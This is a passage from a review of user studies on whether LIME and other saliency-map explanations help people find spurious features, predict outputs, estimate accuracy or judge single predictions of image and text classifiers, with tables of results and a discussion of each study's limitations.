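There is evidence that background knowledge helps people spot problems in a classifier. In the bird experiment, five participants compared the list of features with what they already knew and quickly noticed that cactus and water were suspicious. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. The participants saw predictions for dogs, with maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

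| Median rating | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For the model with misleading backgrounds, most participants said the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. So their expectations helped expose the fault, at least with two of the methods, although some participants still recommended the model. With other faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, participants relied mainly on the predictions and paid little attention to the maps. They could probably tell for themselves when the model had named the wrong breed, so they might depend more on the maps in a field they knew less about.

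Viewers can use their knowledge of animals to judge whether snow is a good reason to call something a wolf, but that knowledge can mislead them if they use it to judge whether the classifier relied on the snow. If a test with the snow hidden shows that it did, they can conclude from what they know about wolves that the classifier is unreliable. When the animal's head is highlighted instead, the same test is needed, but viewers are more likely to skip it because nothing looks wrong.

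Incomplete knowledge can also lead viewers to approve a bad cue. The bird classifier had learned to recognise pine grosbeaks by their red colour, but this fails for females, which are yellow. A viewer who has only seen males would find a highlighted red breast reasonable. The interface included a page of expert knowledge about each species, but two participants who had correctly diagnosed a confusion between woodpeckers didn't consult it for the grosbeaks and missed the fault.

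Viewers can also reject a cue that has some value. Balayn and colleagues call the cactus's relevance ambiguous. If gila woodpeckers usually live among cacti, a cactus is evidence of the species, and a classifier that relies on it might do well if used only in that habitat. The same classifier would fail on a woodpecker photographed on a garden fence. Whether the cue is acceptable depends on where people will use the classifier, so viewers can't judge it just by knowing what a woodpecker looks like.

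### Reducing the bias

Before opening an explanation, users can write down what they expect and what result would change their minds. For example, a user might require at least three of the five highlighted regions to be on the wolf in at least eight of ten photographs before believing that the classifier relies on the wolf. This prevents the user from deciding afterwards that highlighted sky was acceptable. The threshold has to allow for the wolf's size. If the wolf takes up a third of the regions, randomly chosen regions would meet the threshold about once in 13,000 attempts, but if it takes up half, about once in 18. The experiments on birds, reviews and question-answering didn't test whether writing predictions down reduces bias, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

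Control explanations show how convincing meaningless highlights can be. The simplest control, which works with any black-box classifier, highlights five randomly chosen regions from the same segmentation in the same style as LIME's. If viewers find it as persuasive as the real explanation, then the real explanation's persuasiveness is not evidence about the classifier.

An untrained network of the same design makes a tougher control, because it may favour some regions even though it has learned nothing. LIME's default fill changes pixels most in high-contrast regions, and an animal's face often has more contrast than the sky. However, users can't create the untrained network if they only have access to a service that returns predictions. The 2018 randomisation tests showed that this comparison can expose a problem with an explanation method, but they didn't measure whether seeing the controls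 makes viewers more cautious.

Users can also search deliberately for counterexamples. Someone who thinks a classifier relies on the wolf should look for wolves on grass and huskies on snow, including photographs that the classifier gets right. In the bird experiment, participants often discovered faults behind correct predictions by accident, while comparing those predictions with errors. Only half the participants used the interface's search function, which let them check whether a suspected feature occurred only in images with a particular error. A user who has found that the snow matters can replace it in all the test photographs and run LIME again to see what else the classifier depends on.

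Balayn and colleagues saw encouraging signs from two simpler measures. When they warned participants that a correct prediction doesn't make the highlighted features relevant, the participants thought further about possible faults. Participants with several kinds of explanation also checked their hypotheses more often than practitioners in earlier interviews, most of whom skipped that step. Neither observation came from a controlled comparison, and the earlier interviews involved a different task.

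The best-tested remedy is to change the display. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shaded words with bar charts, word length no longer affected the ratings. Their other remedy, adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings, reduced how much ratings drifted during the experiment. A bar chart of region weights beside a LIME picture might also stop large regions from seeming more important than they are, and would show viewers when all five weights are close to zero.

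## Do the highlights help people judge or predict a classifier?

Researchers can test whether highlights help by giving people a task with a right answer, with and without explanations, and comparing their scores. People might have to find a spurious feature, predict the classifier's output for a new image, estimate its accuracy, or decide whether one of its predictions is right. Few such studies used LIME on images. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of saliency maps, covers 68 user studies, of which 57% used Grad-CAM and seven (10%) used LIME.

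### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

LIME's developers ran their largest human experiments on text. For the 2016 paper, they trained two versions of their Christianity-or-atheism newsgroup classifier, one on the original posts and one on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. They also collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifiers outside the newsgroups.

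| Training text | Accuracy on posts kept back from training | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the higher score on the usual accuracy measure was the worse of the two in the real world. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 people. The explanations came either from LIME or from the simpler procedure that removes words one at a time, and the researchers selected the posts either at random or with SP-LIME. People chose well in every condition, but they did better with LIME than with the simpler procedure, and much better when the posts were selected with SP-LIME than at random.

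In the word-deletion experiment mentioned earlier, workers repaired the worse of these two classifiers. Each worker looked at ten posts with ten highlighted words in each. Ten people worked in the first round, producing ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of those, producing 50, and five more worked on each of the 50, producing 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know those pages existed.

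Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that neither experiment had a group without explanations or a test of statistical significance. The missing group matters less for the choice between classifiers, because people who saw only the posts would have had little basis for choosing. It matters more for the repairs, because people given a plain list of the most common words in the posts might also have deleted "Host" and "Posting".

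In one of the 2016 paper's experiments with simulated users, the researchers added ten meaningless features that correlated with the right answer in the training data but not in the test data. A program then chose between pairs of classifiers by counting how many predictions depended on the meaningless features that appeared in the explanations. It chose best when it used LIME explanations of examples selected by SP-LIME. The explanations therefore contained the information needed to choose, but the program could recognise every meaningless feature, and people may not.

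### Why regions are harder than words

Regions don't recur from one photograph to the next as words do between documents, which is why the 2016 paper offered SP-LIME only for text. This difference also makes image classifiers harder to repair. A worker can remove the feature "Posting" by deleting that word from the training text. A viewer who sees several patches of snow first has to decide what they have in common, and even if the viewer correctly identifies snow, the developer has to edit the photographs or collect others.

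The workers could also use everyday knowledge to judge the words, such as knowing that "Host" has nothing to do with God. In a photograph, the suspicious cue may be a property of a region that the classifier can reasonably use, such as the colour of a bird's breast.

### Finding a spurious feature in photographs

In the original husky and wolf experiment, nearly all the students mentioned snow or the background after seeing LIME's explanations, but there was no control group. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, built a similar biased classifier and added control groups, but they tested six methods other than LIME.

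They also changed the measure from whether people trusted the classifier to whether people could predict its answers. A participant studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, the explanations. The participant then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without explanations. Each participant did this three times. Hiding the explanations during the test matters because an explanation can reveal the answer without teaching anything about the classifier. One group never saw explanations, and another saw control maps, which mark whatever stands out in a photograph regardless of the classifier.

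The classifier was wrong on half the photographs, so people who only recognised the animals would have scored 50%. The researchers used the same procedure for two harder tasks, one on leaves and one on foxes. They recruited 1,150 people online and kept 723 after screening, about 30 for each method and task. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
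|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

For huskies and wolves, people shown Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad explanations did significantly better than people shown none. Occlusion is the method here most similar to LIME, since it also hides parts of the image. Its gain of 13 percentage points supports the idea behind the 2016 result, though a LIME picture looks different and combines the effects of hiding many regions at once. This evidence is also stronger than the original result, because the group without explanations had the same chance to notice the snow unaided.

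*How explainable AI affects human performance* reports the most consistent benefits for finding biases, though these depended on the method. In work by Achtibat and colleagues that the review covers, Grad-CAM helped people report that a network relied on a flaw in its data, while people with integrated gradients performed at chance. Maps were also less useful for establishing that a network did not rely on such a flaw, so a developer who sees nothing suspicious can't conclude that the network is free of the problem.

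### Predicting the output for a new image

In the leaf task, the network distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants had to discover that details such as veins and edges mattered. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, but Grad-CAM, the best method for the wolves, did not. This may be because Grad-CAM's coarse maps are better suited to showing a large area of snow than a thin vein. LIME's superpixels are usually coarse too, so LIME might also do better with snow than with veins, but the experiment can't confirm that.

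The fox task used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard network often confused. No explanation method helped, and five of the six average scores were lower than the score without explanations. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed because they show where to look but not what to look for. If the network uses the ears to identify both fox species, the highlights fall on the ears either way, and the viewer still doesn't know whether pointed or broad ears mean "kit fox". To test this, they measured how alike the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, using a score that approximates human judgements of similarity. The methods helped people less when the areas looked more alike, and the highlighted areas for the foxes were very similar with every method. The idea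 is convincing, but the evidence covers only three pairs of classes, which also differ in many other ways.

Alqaraawi and colleagues gave people more examples to learn from and found a smaller effect. They showed 14 photographs to 64 people with a technical background and asked whether a network would detect a cat or, in half the cases, a horse. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half the participants also saw maps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers. Participants never saw a map for the photograph they were asked about.

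Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. Showing the network's scores for different classes had no significant effect.

The gain seems to have come almost entirely from images the network got wrong. The paper gives results for all participants together and, in its conclusion, for those who saw the maps. Because the two groups were equal in size, subtraction gives the results for those who did not see the maps.

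| What the network did | Number of photographs | Correct predictions without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected an animal that was there | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 4 | 30% | 44% |
| Detected an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 45% | 49% |

The researchers caution that they didn't fully balance the order of the photographs, so these differences are tentative. Even with maps, people correctly predicted the network's mistakes less than half the time. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of these photographs.

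The mix of photographs also makes 50% a poor benchmark. The network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71% and beaten both groups. Participants didn't know the mix, but a score of 60.7% still demonstrates very little understanding of the network.

The maps changed what people wrote about the classifier. Those who saw them more often mentioned features in a specific part of the image, such as a horse's legs or tail, and less often mentioned background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which matter to a network but have no location to highlight.

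### Estimating the classifier's accuracy

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative recent comparison that includes LIME. Its results come from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, who were randomly assigned to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. About half had no earlier experience with saliency maps. Everyone read instructions, had to pass a short comprehension test and practised on two examples.

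The classifier was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw three photographs of one class, such as ostriches, with their maps. The participant estimated what percentage of the class's photographs the network would classify correctly, then predicted whether it would get each of six more photographs right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
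| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Grad-CAM did significantly better than LIME on both measures, and better than Guided Backpropagation on the estimates only. LIME and Guided Backpropagation didn't differ significantly. Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was small, at about two more correct judgements out of 72.

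The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three helped. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates as only slightly better than chance, by which they mean 50%. A stricter benchmark would be the error rate of someone who always answers "correct". ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, so if the experiment's photographs were typical, that person would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

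Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from how the maps were displayed. Grad-CAM's maps showed the photograph clearly beneath the colours, while LIME's showed it only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's had no background. The researchers put the original photograph above each map to reduce this difference, but people using LIME still had to match the two pictures. The result therefore applies to LIME as people usually see it, and showing the same region weights differently might work better.

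Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. Satisfaction with the explanations was about 4 out of 5 for all three methods, even though people were wrong on well over a third of the photographs. After the practice trials, 96% of participants agreed that they understood how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier.

### Do automatic scores predict which maps help?

If automatic metrics could predict which explanations help people, researchers could skip most of these experiments. Kares and colleagues scored their maps with seven such metrics. Three measure fidelity: insertion, deletion, and monotonicity, which is whether the class probability rises in line with the map's values as pixels are added back to the image. Two measure how concentrated the map is. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, and localisation measures how much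 of the map falls inside boxes that people drew around the object.

Guided Backpropagation had the best average on four of the seven, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one, but Guided Backpropagation was not the method that helped people most.

The researchers also checked, within each group, whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored better. In the table, "as expected" means better scores went with better estimates, "opposite" means they went with worse ones, and a dash means there was no significant relation.

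| Metric | Best average | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Grad-CAM | – | – | opposite |
| Deletion | Guided Backpropagation | – | as expected | as expected |
| Monotonicity | Guided Backpropagation | – | opposite | – |
| Sparseness | Grad-CAM | – | opposite | opposite |
| Entropy | Guided Backpropagation | opposite | as expected | – |
| Sensitivity | LIME | opposite | – | opposite |
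| Localisation | Guided Backpropagation | as expected | as expected | – |

For LIME, people's estimates were about 2.4 points closer to the truth when the deletion score was 0.1 better, but about one point further off when the insertion score was 0.1 better. Both metrics are supposed to measure fidelity, yet they had opposite relationships to people's accuracy, so neither is a safe substitute for testing people.

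Some of the odd results may come from reading the sparseness scores backwards. Sparseness and entropy both measure concentration, yet they rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. The researchers treated a low sparseness value as good, but in Quantus, the software package they used, a high value means a more concentrated map. If they did misread the scores, the two metrics agree, and both "opposite" results for sparseness become "as expected".

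The analysis also accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. Each metric had only 12 values per group, one per class, so a single class with unusually low accuracy could have produced several of these relations.

Colin and colleagues compared whole methods using the deletion metric. They found at best a weak relation between a method's score and its usefulness, and possibly a negative one, since some of the most faithful methods by that metric helped people least. The "as expected" results for deletion in the table are consistent with this because they compare easy and hard classes under one method. When Kares and colleagues compared methods with one another, the one with the best deletion score didn't help most either. The metric therefore gives little guidance to a developer choosing between LIME and Grad-CAM.

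### Deciding whether one prediction is right

A doctor with a single X-ray wants to know whether this prediction is correct and may not care how the classifier behaves elsewhere.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen et al., 2021) tested whether maps from Grad-CAM and other methods help people judge a classifier. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* reports that participants decided whether a label matched a photograph. The maps didn't improve their decisions about everyday objects. For dog breeds, the maps had no effect overall, but they made decisions worse when the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network. The review suggests that the maps led people who didn't know the breeds to accept the network's wrong answers. On everyday objects, the maps helped AI experts no more than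 laypeople. The maps also did no better than pictures that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, which were made without using the network.

HIVE (2022), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, reached a more favourable result with a different comparison. In one task, participants saw a photograph four times, with a map for each of four possible classes, and were asked which class was right. The classes had neutral names such as "class 1", so participants had to choose from the maps alone. They did better than random guessing, though not with every combination of method and correct or incorrect prediction. This shows that the maps carried some information, but not that they help a person who can read the labels and recognise the animal. HIVE also found that maps could lead people to accept incorrect predictions.

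Specialists haven't clearly done better. Sayres and colleagues found that integrated gradients maps helped doctors recognise diabetic eye disease when it was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy eyes. The review describes other experiments in which maps usually failed to improve medical diagnoses, and one in which they didn't help experts identify mines in sonar images.

One likely reason is that a map doesn't let the user check the answer. A doctor can use it to find a spot on the retina, but still has to decide whether the spot is a haemorrhage. If the doctor had already seen the spot, the map only adds the impression that there is evidence for the computer's answer.

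### Tasks about the classifier and tasks about the image

*How explainable AI affects human performance* proposes that these results fit a pattern in which saliency maps help more when people judge the classifier than when they judge the image. Of its 68 studies, 47 compared maps with no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because some studies found different results in different conditions. Most of the convincing benefits came from tasks about the classifier, particularly finding biases.

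The pattern has exceptions. The fox experiment was about the classifier, yet the maps were useless. Of the studies that asked people to predict a classifier's answers or accuracy, some found benefits, some found none and one found harm. But maps shown as feedback during training helped people learn to classify images themselves, and one kind of map helped experienced chess players choose their moves.

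In the tasks where highlights helped, knowing where to look gives people much of the answer. A learner who sees which part of a leaf matters can study that part next time, and a chess player needs to know which squares matter. The review reaches much the same conclusion. The usefulness of knowing where to look explains the exceptions better than the division between tasks about the classifier and tasks about the image, which is partly a matter of labelling. The review acknowledges that it classed "does this fragment match this word?" as a task about the image and "do you accept the AI's label for this image?" as a task about the AI, although the two have the same structure.

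In tasks about the classifier, maps mostly helped when the classifier was wrong, as in the cat and horse experiment, whereas in tasks about the image they helped only when the classifier was right. This makes sense because a highlight on the wrong spot helps a developer find a fault in the classifier, but leads a doctor to look at the wrong part of the image.

The review doesn't show how large these effects are, because it counted findings without combining their sizes and didn't exclude studies with weak methods. Only 53% of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance.

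### Why the studies disagree

How much the maps seem to help depends a good deal on the comparison. HIVE compared people using maps with random guessing, which is much easier to beat than people who see the same photographs without maps. Even the second comparison doesn't show whether the person adds anything to the classifier. When researchers compared people using maps with the AI working alone, the people usually did no better.

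People can recognise ordinary objects, such as a lighthouse, without highlights, so an experiment that uses easy photographs can fail to find a benefit even if the highlights are good. The same photographs can be useful for studying the classifier, because people who find them easy may not realise that the network can get them wrong.

When a task doesn't depend on location, the quality of the map makes little difference. In an experiment on guessing people's ages from photographs of their faces, participants did no better with proper maps than with distorted ones. They knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to estimate an age from them.

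At least 62% of the studies in the review used laypeople, and only 9% used experts in the subject of the images. Experience can change which display works. Among radiologists looking for fractures, those with more expertise benefited from finely detailed maps, while the choice of colours mattered more for those with less. Sessions are also often short. Colin and colleagues gave people 15 training examples and had them finish in five to eight minutes, which is weak evidence about how an engineer would do after examining one classifier for months.

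Researchers also disagree because they measure different things. People can trust a classifier more without making better decisions, and if the classifier is biased, their trust should fall. Even a performance score may measure how well people understand the image rather than the classifier. In *SketchXplain* (2026), participants saw each image for at most a sixth of a second and named the facial expression it conveyed. The instructions didn't ask them to predict the AI's answer. People may understand an image that quickly and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do.

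### How much of this evidence concerns LIME?

Direct comparisons of LIME with Grad-CAM mostly favour Grad-CAM. Besides their own result, Kares and colleagues cite a game-based experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2023) in which Grad-CAM helped people more. They also cite a study by Khadivpour and colleagues (2022) that found similar accuracy with the two methods. That study had only 20 participants, who each made five predictions per condition, so it could have detected only a very large difference. Sokol and Flach ran a user study of LIMEtree, their tree-based version of LIME, and the review counts it among the extensions that helped people more than standard maps did.

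Users of a black-box classifier can't use Grad-CAM. Their alternative to LIME is often another method that hides parts of the image, or no explanation at all, so they need comparisons with those more than a comparison with Grad-CAM.

*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) has a more suitable design. Of its seven groups, one received LIME explanations, one SHAP, one another saliency map and one no explanations. The other three received descriptions of facial movements, such as "inner brow raised", in words, pictures or both. But the results may not apply to skin lesions or satellite images, because people have a lifetime of practice in reading faces and the parts of a face have familiar names.

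There is even less evidence on whether LIME helps clinicians. Participants in the study by Ihongbe and colleagues tended to prefer Grad-CAM to LIME, but a preference doesn't show which method leads to better diagnoses. The eye-disease experiment measured diagnoses, but it used integrated gradients, whose fine-grained maps look very different from LIME's regions. A hospital considering LIME would need to compare the diagnoses doctors make when they see only the classifier's prediction with those they make when they also see LIME's highlights. The test would need to include enough healthy patients and wrong predictions to reveal any harm.
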